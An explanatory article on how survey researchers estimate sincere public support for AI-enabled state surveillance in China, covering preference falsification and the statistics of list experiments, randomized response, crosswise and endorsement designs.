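# Measuring Real Public Consent to AI-Enabled Surveillance When People May Hide Their Views

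## Why might approval in a survey not amount to consent?

Opinion surveys in China regularly find that about nine in ten people approve of the national government and that majorities accept state monitoring of public places and online communication. Most of these surveys use direct questions, whose answers reveal the respondent's view to whoever collects them. Chinese officials and state media cite the results as proof that the ruling Communist Party is legitimate. Many political scientists doubt that the results prove this, because respondents live under the government they are rating and cannot tell whether it will see their answers.

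The best-known figure comes from a long-running face-to-face survey that Harvard's Ash Center designed and a Chinese polling firm carried out. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reported that 93.1 per cent of respondents in 2016 were satisfied with the central government. Respondents rated its performance from 1 to 4, and two-thirds of the satisfied chose 3, "fairly satisfied". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported in *Harvard study finds Chinese citizens' satisfaction with government performance 'increasingly'* (2020) that the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying had answered American criticism by putting support for and satisfaction with the party at over 93 per cent. This presented a mostly lukewarm rating of the central government as support for the party. CGTN cited the finding again in *What drives people's trust in China's governing party?*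 (2026), an article for the party's 105th anniversary, ten years after the interviews.

In a 2019 online survey of four countries, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 67 per cent of Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition, compared with 38 per cent of Germans. Facial recognition is one form of AI-enabled surveillance, in which the state uses software to identify, track or profile people at scale. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) describes several Chinese examples. Urban camera networks use facial recognition and automated alerts to find and follow particular people. The authorities also track phones through GPS and mobile-network data, and compile calls, messages and browsing histories into profiles of individual behaviour. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health-code apps sorted people by their risk of exposure, and officials used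 the results to control where they could go. Police officers whom Chen and Zhan interviewed in a southern Chinese city in 2022 favoured phone location data, which was accurate and needed only city-level permission, whereas data from the messaging app WeChat needed permission from the province.

Consent to AI-enabled surveillance means support that is sincere, informed and free of fear. Medicine has a similar standard, under which a patient's signature counts for little if the patient did not know what the operation involved or signed under threat. A survey respondent who answers "support" may be insincere, uninformed or afraid, and the recorded answer would be the same.

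### Private and public preference

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the economist Timur Kuran. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which they convey to others. Preference falsification means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because one expects punishment or disapproval.

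Kuran treats falsification as the outcome of a trade-off. Put the government's programme at 0 and the opposition's at 1. Let x be a person's private preference on that scale and y the preference he or she declares. The person chooses the y that makes this sum as large as possible:

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is what a person gains or loses by being known to hold view y, from camaraderie to punishment. N is the value of keeping one's integrity, which shrinks as the declared view y moves away from the private view x. Someone at x = 0.8 clearly prefers the opposition, and gets N(0.2) from siding with the government and N(0.8) from siding with the opposition. This person will publicly back the government whenever the reputational advantage of doing so is larger than N(0.8) − N(0.2). The person's influence on who governs does not enter the calculation, because one voice among millions changes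 almost nothing.

In Kuran's model, the reputational rewards for joining a camp rise with the camp's apparent size, so opposing a government is riskier when it looks popular. Kuran used this in *Now out of Never* (1991) to explain why the fall of the Communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everybody, including the people who took part. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments so thoroughly that they collectively misjudged how weak those governments were. Once enough people were no longer afraid to show what they thought, others could join them at lower risk, and open opposition grew very quickly.

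One difficulty with this explanation is that private preferences are by definition hard to observe before a revolution. Kuran accepts this and predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world. The revolutions of 1989 are good evidence that a large hidden opposition can exist under a government that looks secure, but we can't infer from them how large the hidden opposition is in another country today, or whether there is one.

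Kuran also assumes, to keep the model simple, that everybody declares for one side. Survey respondents, however, can skip a question or answer "don't know". Doing this to withhold a view is self-censorship, which differs from preference falsification in that the person states nothing false. It is also easier to measure. Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, used the World Values Survey, which asks people in almost 100 countries the same questions. For each national sample, they took the rate of missing answers on three questions about the regime (confidence in government, democracy and human rights) and subtracted the rate on three harmless ones, such as life satisfaction, to adjust for people who simply have few opinions. The excess averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 points in full democracies, and a handful of authoritarian countries accounted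 for the difference. China was one of them, with some of the highest scores in the 2001, 2007 and 2012 surveys.

Shen and Truex reason that people answering in fear would refuse to answer more often, so they doubt that citizens of most autocracies are faking their support on a large scale. This seems fair where fear is mild. Where it is severe, a refusal may itself look like criticism and "satisfied" may be the safest answer, so a low rate of missing answers would be poor evidence of candour. Shen and Truex also note that the harshest governments do not allow such surveys. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, Truex (2025) estimates that roughly 10 per cent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime.

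Preference falsification and self-censorship are behaviors, whereas sensitivity bias is the error in a survey estimate that arises when people misreport on a sensitive subject, whatever their motive. It occurs in democracies too. An American who hides a racist opinion from an interviewer adds to sensitivity bias without having anything to fear from the state. Finding sensitivity bias in a Chinese survey therefore does not by itself show that respondents fear the state.

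### Five meanings of a "support" answer

A respondent who ticks "support" beside a question about facial-recognition cameras may simply mean it. Some of the approval recorded in Chinese surveys does look like real opinion. Cunningham and colleagues found that satisfaction moved with people's material circumstances and rose most among poorer and inland residents, whom the government's new welfare spending was meant to help. Respondents also rated their township governments well below the central government, but this is weaker evidence that they answered honestly, because complaining about a township official is much safer than complaining about the national leadership. Overall, Truex judges that surveys inflate support for the party but that the party still enjoys broad support.

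Some respondents may say they approve out of fear. Truex has never personally heard of a Chinese citizen getting into trouble over a survey answer, but people can be afraid without many such examples. Someone who opens a survey link on a phone does not know who the researchers are or whether the government can see the answers. Scholars disagree about how often this leads to false answers. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) cites recent evidence that preference falsification may be less extensive than scholars commonly assume.

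People also express approval out of deference, without feeling threatened. The economist Yasheng Huang, whom Truex quotes, warns that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a questionnaire like a school exam and try to guess the standard answer. Politeness towards an interviewer at the door has much the same effect. Some of these respondents may have no strong view to hide.

Approval can also be honest but uninformed. A person may support cameras because they understand them to catch thieves, without knowing that they are also used against petitioners or dissidents. In two online experiments, Chen and Zhan told everyone about the benefits of surveillance, and told randomly chosen groups that the state also used it to monitor the population, to repress dissidents, or both. Support was significantly lower among people who had read about these purposes, especially for the monitoring of phones.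 Support depends on purpose outside China too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports American survey evidence in which almost 70 per cent supported tracking the phone of someone who appeared likely to commit a crime, while more people opposed than supported using the same technology to track people at protests. When a survey question doesn't state the purpose, an answer of "support" therefore shows support only for whatever purpose the respondent had in mind.

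Resignation is harder to document. A resigned respondent ticks "support" because the cameras are already up, nobody asked, and objecting seems pointless. Václav Havel's description of "living within the lie" in Communist Czechoslovakia and Lisa Wedeen's account of Syrians who performed loyalty "as if" they believed in it, both of which Shen and Truex discuss, come close to describing this. But the people in those accounts knew they were pretending, whereas a fully resigned person may have stopped holding a contrary opinion or never formed one. Kuran's account of Eastern Europe suggests how people become resigned. He argues that by hiding their dislike, citizens made their governments seem invincible, and that this appearance then misled the citizens themselves.

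### What a more private question can detect

Researchers have developed indirect methods, which estimate how many people in a group hold a view without revealing any one person's view. These methods can detect fear and deference because respondents whose individual views stay hidden need not fear punishment or try to satisfy the researcher. This works only if respondents understand and trust the method. Someone who suspects that the software logs everything, or who keeps looking for the standard answer out of habit, will answer an indirect question much as they answered the direct one.

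Approval can be sincere and still fall short of consent, because a person may be uninformed or resigned. Uninformed supporters would give the same answer anonymously. So would resigned supporters, because their lack of enthusiasm is part of their actual opinion. Kuran's test for a private preference is the secret ballot, and a person can pass that test while knowing almost nothing about what is on the ballot.

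In an invented example, 90 out of 100 people answer "support" when an interviewer asks them directly about police cameras. Of these, 45 approve and know how the police use the footage, 15 are afraid, 10 are giving the expected answer, 15 approve only because they do not know about the political uses, and 5 are resigned. A perfect indirect method would put support at 65, because it would exclude only those who are afraid or giving the expected answer. The direct-indirect gap of 25 points would not separate those two groups. Only 45 people consent, and neither method measures that number. A population in which 65 people gave informed approval and nobody was ignorant or resigned could also produce results of 90 and 65.

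Telling these two populations apart takes another kind of study. An information experiment, such as Chen and Zhan's, has a random part of the sample read a fact about how the state uses the data before answering. This can show how much support depends on not knowing such facts. Resignation might show up in answers to questions about alternatives, such as whether respondents would choose the system if they could vote on it, though people who cannot imagine an alternative may find the question meaningless.

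The mix of motives behind approval matters for entrenchment, the condition in which a form of control is so secure that opposition, elections or splits in the elite can no longer remove it. Support based on fear can disappear quickly if people discover how many others also privately object, although surveillance that identifies the first dissenters may prevent that discovery. Support based on ignorance is secure as long as people do not learn what the systems are for. Chen and Zhan think that a government that pushes monitoring too far into private life risks provoking resistance that undermines its own stability. Xu (2023) is less hopeful, finding that digital surveillance suppresses political participation and arguing that it is unintrusive enough to expand rapidly without much resistance. Support based on resignation could be the most durable, since resigned people have no hidden opinion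 that a crisis could bring into the open.

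## How does a list experiment estimate what people will not say?

When political scientists suspect that respondents are hiding their views, they most often use a list experiment, which asks people how many items on a list they agree with but not which ones. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in a 1984 dissertation as the "item count technique" and used it to study drug use. Political scientists first used it in a 1991 American survey on racial prejudice.

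Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues ran a list experiment in Russia in January 2015 (*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, 2023). They randomly divided a national sample of about 1,600 people into two groups. The control group saw the names of three leaders of parties in Russia's tolerated opposition, and each person stated how many of the three they generally supported. The treatment group saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin. On average, the control group supported 1.11 politicians and the treatment group supported 1.92.

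Only chance decided who saw which list, so the two groups should support the first three politicians about equally often. The extra 0.81 in the treatment group must therefore come from Putin, which puts his support at 81 per cent. In general:

estimated share = mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group

The two means would be about equal if nobody supported Putin and would differ by one if everybody did. An interviewer cannot tell whether a person who answers "two" supports him, because different combinations of items give that count.

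The three harmless names are the control items. Ahlquist (2018), in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, summarises the usual advice for choosing them, which is to include one item that most people accept and one that few accept, along with items that rarely go together. This makes extreme counts less common and the totals less variable.

Researchers usually also ask some respondents about the sensitive item directly. They often ask the control group, after it has finished the list, because its members have not yet seen the item. The direct estimate minus the list estimate is called the direct-indirect gap.

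The gap between list estimates and direct answers can depend on wording. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) uses a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election as its worked example. The control items included seeing campaign posters and meeting a politician. One treatment group saw the extra item "You received money from a party or politician", and another saw an item about having voted for a party or politician because of such money. The paper's counts give list estimates of about 20 per cent for receiving money and about 23 per cent for voting because of it. The first estimate was close to the direct answers, but the second was well above them. Kenyans seem to have been willing to admit taking the money, but less willing to admit that it had influenced their vote. The second estimate should not exceed the first, since nobody can be influenced by money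 they never received, but estimates this noisy can easily come out in the wrong order.

### The two assumptions

Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, set out what has to be true for the subtraction to work. Write Y(0) for the number of items a person would report on the short list, Y(1) for the number the same person would report on the long list, and Z for their true view on the sensitive item, which is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Then for every respondent:

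Y(1) = Y(0) + Z

This method relies on two assumptions. The first, "no design effect", is that adding the sensitive item does not change a person's total for the other items. The second, "no liars", is that people count the sensitive item if they agree with it and leave it out if they don't. People may lie about the control items, as long as they would report the same total for those items on either list.

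In Blair and colleagues' theory, people misreport only when four conditions hold. They have somebody in mind who might judge their answer, such as an interviewer or the police, and they think that person or group could learn it. They also have an idea of which answer would be preferred and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. A list experiment is meant to make people more truthful, but it changes only their belief that somebody could learn their answer. Chinese respondents who fill in a list still know what the party would like to hear and what might happen to critics.

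### How much precision the list costs

Suppose that, in an invented survey, 1,000 people see the short list and report a mean of 1.40 items, while another 1,000 see the long list and report a mean of 2.00. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual counts vary, is 0.9 in both groups. The estimate is 2.00 − 1.40 = 0.60, or 60 per cent. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

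√(0.9²/1,000 + 0.9²/1,000) = 0.040

The usual 95 per cent margin is about twice the standard error, so the result is 60 per cent plus or minus 8 points.

If the researchers had instead asked all 2,000 people directly and 60 per cent had agreed, the standard error would have been √(0.6 × 0.4/2,000) = 0.011, for a margin of about 2 points. The list's variance, the square of its standard error, is roughly 13 times that of the direct question. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of respondents, the researchers would need about 27,000 people for the list to match the direct question's precision.

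Blair and colleagues get a similar answer, 14 times, from values typical of published studies. For N respondents split evenly between the two lists, they give the variance of the estimate as

[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

where π is the true share who agree with the sensitive item, V is the variance of the control count, and C is the covariance between the control count and the true answer to the sensitive item. With π at 0.5, V at 0.75 and C at 0.025, the three terms in the bracket are 0.25, 3.00 and 0.10. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance therefore comes from the control items, which are also what hides each person's answer.

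Researchers can recover some of the lost precision. Well-chosen control items reduce the variance by 40 to 55 per cent. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different control items, and the sensitive item appears on only one of them. This halves the variance because every respondent sees the sensitive item once. Combining the list with direct answers reduces the variance by 12 to 50 per cent. The largest reduction that Blair and colleagues record, 88 per cent, comes from a study of an anti-abortion ballot measure in which the researchers already knew the official vote totals. Researchers seldom have that option in an autocracy, where the official vote totals may be false as well.

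Whether the loss is worth it depends on how badly people misreport when asked directly. The expected squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance. With 2,000 respondents and Blair and colleagues' typical values, the standard error is 4.09 points for the list and 1.10 for the direct question. If the list's assumptions hold, it has no bias, and the two methods are equally accurate when

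bias² + 1.10² = 4.09²

which gives a bias of 3.9 points. If the direct question is off by less than that, it will usually be closer to the truth than the list, even though it is biased. With 1,000 respondents the threshold is 5.6 points. Both figures are in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, an undated list of corrections to the article, which printed slightly different ones.

Showing that misreporting exists is harder, because the researcher has to distinguish the gap between the direct answers and the list estimate from chance. With 1,000 respondents, the bias must exceed 16 points for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 2,000, a study will often miss a bias of 10 points. Comparing two groups in a sample of 2,000 is harder still, because their true shares must differ by more than 20 points for a list experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the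 difference. Researchers can therefore learn little from list experiments of ordinary size about whether, for instance, city dwellers are more sincere than villagers in their support for the government.

### When the count gives people away

With three control items and one sensitive item, a person in the treatment group can report a count from 0 to 4. A count of 1, 2 or 3 hides their view on the sensitive item, but 4 reveals that they agree with it and 0 reveals that they do not. People who want to conceal their view may shift their answer by one to avoid these extremes. Researchers call this a ceiling effect at the top of the scale and a floor effect at the bottom.

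Blair and Imai mostly consider people with something shameful to admit, such as racial hatred, who report 3 because 4 would incriminate them. When the question is about support for a government, the dangerous view is opposition, and people who agree with nothing on the list would reveal it by reporting 0. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people in the invented treatment group are in this position and report 1 instead. The researchers then record a mean of 2.05 instead of the true 2.00, and their estimate of support rises from 60 to 65 per cent. This floor effect makes the government look more popular than it is, so a list experiment can miss part of the opposition it was meant to find.

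The control group gives the better estimate of how many people a list would expose, because its members are not asked about the sensitive item and so have no reason to hide their answers. Counting extreme answers among people who do see that item is less reliable, since finding none may mean that everyone who would have given one changed their answer. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) is a recent example that uses a double list. About 5 per cent of control respondents on one list and 4 per cent on the other agreed with every control item, so agreeing with the sensitive item too would have exposed only a small group.

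Control items that other people can check weaken the protection further. In the Kenyan survey, anybody who walked through a neighbourhood could see whether politicians had put up posters there, and a chief would remember who he had discussed the campaign with. Someone who knows a respondent's true answers to all the control items can subtract them from the count and work out the sensitive answer. A statement about a taste or an opinion is therefore safer than one about an action that leaves a record. A state that compiles people's messages, movements and browsing can check many more items than a pollster might expect. Respondents who know this may trust the list less, so a list experiment may work worst among the people whose opinion of surveillance matters most.

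### When the extra item changes the other answers

People could count the control items differently on the longer list for several reasons. They may find it harder to keep track of the items, judge them in comparison with one another, or interpret them differently because of the sensitive one. Some may also lower their whole count to distance themselves from the sensitive item.

A Spanish survey from 2020 seems to show this distancing. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, asked 1,965 people how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards. The control list had labour unionists, multi-millionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the treatment list added immigrants. Among left-leaning respondents, the mean count was lower on the longer list, which gives an impossible estimate that minus 11 per cent of them disliked immigrants. Rinken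 and colleagues suspect that some left-leaning people reported very low counts so that nobody could take them for xenophobes. The estimate is only just distinguishable from zero at the loose 90 per cent confidence level, but centrist and right-leaning respondents did not react this way, which fits the explanation.

The same motive could work in the other direction when people are supposed to endorse the extra item. Rinken and colleagues point out that respondents eager to show agreement might raise their count by more than one. In a survey about a ruling party, this would inflate the estimate of support, as a floor effect would.

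Blair and Imai devised a test for design effects. Adding an item to the list should either leave a person's count unchanged or raise it by one. Because counts should not fall, the share of people reporting 0 should be no larger in the treatment group than in the control group, and the same applies to the share reporting 1 or less, and so on up the scale. If 10 per cent of the control group report 0 and 16 per cent of the treatment group do, some people must have lowered their counts. Because counts should not rise by more than one, everyone who would report 0 on the short list should report 0 or 1 on the long one. The share of the treatment group reporting 0 or 1 should therefore be at least as large as the share of the control group reporting 0. The test checks whether the data break any of these rules by more than chance would explain.

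Blair and colleagues had enough information to run the test on 166 list experiments, and 160 passed. The Spanish experiment also passed, despite its negative estimate among left-leaning respondents. Blair and Imai themselves warn that a pass does not prove that the assumption holds, because the test often has too little data to detect a problem, and because people who raise their counts can cancel out people who lower them.

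When a large majority agrees with the sensitive item, as in studies of popular governments, the test is also much worse at detecting deflated counts than inflated ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of people support the government and say so when asked directly, and that a fifth of the sample, all of them supporters, forget one control item when the list gets longer. Each of these people adds one for the government and loses one for the forgotten item, so their count doesn't change. The data look the same as if 70 per cent supported the government and everyone counted correctly. The test finds no violation, and the researcher would conclude that 20 per cent of the sample are hiding their opposition. Undercounting that grows with the length of a list is called artificial deflation. Frye and colleagues look for it with placebo lists, which add an item that nobody has reason to hide.

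### Careless counting

Many survey errors come from people hurrying, misreading the instructions or tapping the nearest option, rather than from fear. Ahlquist considers respondents who replace their true count with a random one, with each possible number equally likely. On the control group's list of three items, their answers run from 0 to 3 and average 1.5. On the treatment group's list of four, they run from 0 to 4 and average 2. The difference is half an item for lists of any length, whatever these respondents think of the sensitive item, so they affect the estimate as if 50 per cent of them agreed with it.

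Ahlquist concludes that random answers lead researchers to overestimate how common the sensitive item is. This is right for rare traits, which list experiments have usually been designed to find, but random answers lead researchers to underestimate support for a popular government. Suppose true support is 90 per cent and 20 per cent of respondents, supporters and opponents alike, are careless. The careful 80 per cent contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the estimate. The careless contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 if they choose at random, so the estimate is 82 per cent. If they instead always give the same count, such as "2" on either list, they add nothing to the difference between the groups, and the estimate falls to 72 per cent. Ahlquist also examines people who always pick the highest number available, which pushes the estimate up. He does not suggest that this error is common, but examines it because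 it is the most damaging kind.

| What the careless 20 per cent do | Estimate if true share is 90% | Estimate if true share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a count at random | 82% | 18% |
| Give the same count on either list | 72% | 8% |
| Choose the highest count available | 92% | 28% |

These calculations assume that nobody is hiding their views. If a direct question correctly recorded 90 per cent support, the researcher would still find a gap between the direct and indirect estimates of 8 points in the random case and 18 points in the fixed-count case, and would mistake honest supporters for secret opponents.

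The size of the gap also depends on how the careless people answer the direct question. If they answered yes or no at random, the direct question would also give 82 per cent, and the gap from random counts would disappear. If they agreed with whatever was on the screen, it would give 92 per cent, and the gap would be larger. Counting several items is more work than answering one question, so it seems likely that more people are careless on the list.

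Careless answers cause more trouble for the regression models that researchers use to find out who holds the sensitive view. Blair and Imai's methods, for example, relate the counts to age, education and other characteristics, and use the data more efficiently than simple subtraction. The most efficient model assumes that everyone who reports 0 or the maximum answered the sensitive item truthfully. Ahlquist points out that a well-designed list leaves very few people at these extremes, so a handful of careless answers there can distort the result. In his simulations with 1,000 respondents, error at the top of the scale did more damage to the most efficient model than to the difference in means.

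### What thirty years of list experiments found

Blair and colleagues tried to collect every list experiment run up to the end of 2017. They found 487, reported in 154 papers. They could compare the list with a direct question in 285 cases, and analysed the 264 in which researchers had expected people to misreport in a particular direction. The table gives their averages by subject. A positive gap means that more people agreed when asked directly than the list implied.

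| Subject | Expected misreporting | Studies | Average gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian governments | Overstated | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian governments | Understated | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling one's vote | Understated | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Voting in elections | Overstated | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 |
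| Religious prejudice | Understated | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Prejudice against gay people | Understated | 16 | −1 | −8 to +6 |
| Acceptance of gay people | Overstated | 5 | −2 | −19 to +14 |

The largest average gap is on the subject where an honest answer could do the respondent the most harm. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no bias in questions about prejudice, one of the first subjects studied with the method. Either people report their prejudices more freely than researchers had assumed, or the list doesn't give them enough cover to admit prejudices they hide when asked directly.

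By the accuracy rule above, a gap of 14 points justifies a list experiment with 2,000 respondents, or even 1,000, if the experiment's assumptions hold. For the prejudice questions, a direct question would usually have been more accurate. In 98 of the 264 studies, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate, and only 59 studies were large enough both to improve on the direct question and to detect the bias reliably. Blair and colleagues add that protecting respondents and research staff may be worth the lost precision. This seems right where a frank answer could lead to arrest, even if a direct question would be more accurate.

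The 14-point average comes from only two countries. The study-by-study charts in Blair, Coppock and Moor's *Supplementary Materials* show that 14 of the 21 experiments are from Russia and 7 are from China. Some of them don't measure support for the government in any narrow sense. One Chinese item is about owning one's house forever, and another is about a disputed island. The results also vary widely. The largest gap, 43 points, comes from a survey on approval of the president's work that the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, ran in March 2015. In the same month, Frye and colleagues used the same pollster and two lists of politicians and found gaps of only 8 and 9 points for Putin. Public opinion cannot have changed enough within a month to explain that difference, so much of it must be due to the lists or to chance. Blair and colleagues estimate that the true bias in half of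 such studies lies between 4.5 and 23.9 points, with a 95 per cent range of −14 to +42.

Blair and colleagues had no independent record of what respondents truly thought, so the gap measures bias only if the list experiments worked. If careless counting or artificial deflation lowered the list estimates, some of the 14 points are an error of the method. This is a real possibility for popular governments, since the invented example above produced gaps of 8 and 18 points without any fear. Missing studies may also have distorted the averages, since several scholars told Blair and colleagues that they had run a list experiment, "not found anything" and never published it.

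Two other meta-analyses found an average difference of about 9 points between list experiments and direct questions. Rinken and colleagues report that Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, found an average improvement of 8.5 points, but disappointing results on highly sensitive subjects, where the method should help most. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* found, across 246 results from 54 studies, that respondents are 8.9 points more likely to select a sensitive item on a list than when asked directly.

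Careless counting, rather than greater honesty, could explain much of the 8.9-point difference. The careless-counting table shows that when 10 per cent of people have an embarrassing habit and a fifth of respondents count at random, the list experiment gives an estimate of 18 per cent. The extra 8 points come entirely from random counting. Random counting raises the estimate for a rare habit and lowers it for support for a popular government. Both errors go in the direction in which researchers expect the truth to lie, and for an embarrassing habit they usually assume that the higher estimate is the better one.

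*When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) examines how an average can also hide people who misreport in opposite directions. If 10 per cent of a sample pretend to support the government because they fear the police, and another 10 per cent pretend to oppose it because their friends do, the gap between the direct answers and the list estimate is zero, although a fifth of the sample has lied. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it appears. Researchers can best test whether a list experiment gets truthful answers by asking about something they can check in records, such as whether people voted.

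## How do randomized response and other indirect methods work, and do they match known facts?

A list experiment hides a person's view among other items, and randomized response uses chance to hide it. Stanley Warner introduced randomized response in 1965, and most later versions, including the crosswise model, use the same arithmetic. Researchers have tested several of these methods against known facts, such as the result of a referendum, but the results differ on which methods work.

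### Letting a spinner choose the statement

*Do they really wash their hands?* describes a version in which the respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer cannot see. The spinner lands on a statement such as "I support X" with probability p, and otherwise on the opposite, "I do not support X". The respondent answers "yes" or "no" without revealing the statement, so a "yes" can come from a supporter or an opponent.

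Let π be the share of people who support X. Supporters say "yes" when the spinner lands on "I support X", which happens with probability p. Opponents say "yes" when it lands on "I do not support X", which happens with probability 1 − p. Across the whole sample,

yes-rate = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

The researchers know p because they designed the spinner, and they can observe the yes-rate. Solving for π gives

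π = (yes-rate + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 54 per cent of people say "yes", the estimate is (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.40, or 60 per cent. The formula does not work at p = 0.5, because supporters and opponents would then say "yes" equally often and their answers would not show which view they held.

Dividing by 2p − 1, which is 0.4 here, also multiplies the chance error in the yes-rate by 2.5. With n respondents, the estimate has a variance of (0.54 × 0.46 / 0.4²)/n, or 1.55/n. A direct question answered honestly would have a variance of (0.6 × 0.4)/n, or 0.24/n, so the variance of Warner's design is about 6.5 times as large. With 2,000 respondents, its margin of error is about 5.5 points, compared with 2 for the direct question and 8 for the invented list experiment in the previous section. The difference in variance is greater for a very popular government, reaching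 nearly 16 times that of a direct question if true support is 90 per cent.

A single answer still gives some information about a respondent's view. Suppose an official knows that 40 per cent of people oppose X and sees that a respondent said "no". Out of every 100 people, 28 are opponents who say "no" (0.7 × 40) and 18 are supporters who say "no" (0.3 × 60). The chance that this respondent opposes X rises from 40 per cent to 28/46, or 61 per cent. If the question is repeated with a new spin and the respondent says "no" again, the chance rises to 78 per cent.

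The table shows how these figures change with p when 60 per cent of people support X.

| Chance of getting "I support X" | Chance that someone who says "no" is an opponent | Chance that someone who says "yes" is an opponent | Variance compared with a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 31% | 26 times |
| 0.7 | 61% | 22% | 6.5 times |
| 0.8 | 73% | 14% | 2.9 times |
| 0.9 | 86% | 7% | 1.6 times |
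| 1 (direct question) | 100% | 0% | 1 |

A better device cannot remove this trade-off, because researchers and the official see the same answers. At p = 0.6, a "no" is only weak evidence against anybody, but the survey would need 52,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. The table also shows that "yes" is always the safer answer. A frightened person who realizes this has a reason to say "yes" whatever the spinner shows. So does a loyal supporter who lands on "I do not support X" and doesn't want to look disloyal by truthfully saying "no".

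### Forced answers and birthdays

In a forced-response design, chance decides whether a person answers truthfully or gives a fixed answer. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, used this design to ask people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum. Respondents tossed a coin in private and said "yes" if it landed on heads or if they had voted "yes". Half the sample should say "yes" because of the coin, and the "yes" voters in the other half should say it truthfully, so the expected share of "yes" answers is ½ + ½π, where π is the share who voted "yes". Of those who answered, 68.5 per cent said "yes". This gives π = 2 × 0.685 − 1 = 0.37, so about 37 per cent voted "yes" and 63 per cent voted "no".

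This design protects only people who say "yes". Anyone whose coin landed on heads should have said "yes", so a "no" reveals that the person did not vote for the measure. In a survey about a government, people whose coin landed on heads would have to say "I do not support it" to protect real opponents. Half of the government's supporters would then have to say falsely that they do not support it. Some would refuse, which would inflate the estimate of support. Suppose that true support is 60 per cent and that a tenth of respondents, supporters and opponents alike, always say "I support it". A direct question would put support at 64 per cent, but the coin version would put it at 74 per cent, because the formula doubles the share who say they support the government.

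The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, is meant to remove the safe answer. Respondents see a sensitive statement next to a harmless one whose frequency researchers know, and say only whether their two answers are the same or different. Atsusaka and Stevenson (2020) give an example from Costa Rica in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*. The sensitive statement is about being willing to bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket, and the harmless one is "My mother was born in October, November, or December". If 65 per cent of people say that both or neither are true, and a quarter of mothers have birthdays in those months, Warner's formula, with the mother's birthday replacing the spinner, gives (0.65 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1), or 20 per cent willing to pay a bribe.

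Atsusaka and Stevenson describe the respondent's privacy as fully protected, which is true in that neither answer proves anything. But someone who says that exactly one statement is true has a 43 per cent chance of being willing to pay the bribe, compared with 20 per cent for the population. Birthdays are also a poor choice when respondents fear the government will see their answers, because an official with access to birth records could look up the mother's birthday and work out the sensitive answer with certainty.

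Researchers have devised harmless statements whose truth cannot be looked up in any registry. Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2024), in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, showed athletes five random numbers, asked them to memorise one, and then showed another five numbers. The harmless statement was that the memorised number had appeared again. The software controls how many numbers reappear, which sets p, the probability that the statement is true, but the athlete never reveals which number they chose.

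The crosswise model works only if researchers know how often the harmless statement is true, if that statement is unrelated to the sensitive one, and if respondents follow the instructions. An extended version checks for one way respondents may fail to follow them. Half the sample sees a harmless statement that is true for few people, such as having a birthday in November or December, and the other half sees one that is true for most, such as having a birthday in the other ten months. The two halves should give the same estimate, but the estimates diverge if many people choose "different" because it feels safer. The check cannot detect people who answer at random, because they cause the same error in both halves.

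### Measuring support without asking about it

An endorsement experiment measures attitudes to a ruler indirectly. Half the sample rates a policy, and the other half rates the same policy after reading that the ruler backs it. If the second group rates the policy higher, researchers infer that people like the ruler. Respondents never have to state an opinion of the ruler. This may explain why Rosenfeld and colleagues report that the method has worked well in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where about 40 per cent of respondents refused to answer direct questions about militant groups.

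It is difficult to turn a change in ratings into an estimate of the share of the population that supports a policy. In Mississippi, Rosenfeld and colleagues reversed the usual design and asked people to rate the governor, Phil Bryant. About 67 per cent of the control group had a favourable opinion of him, compared with 63 per cent of those who were told that he had campaigned for the measure. A statistical model converted this small drop into an estimate that most voters had rejected the measure. Such estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and the results are so noisy that researchers usually need to ask each respondent about several policies.

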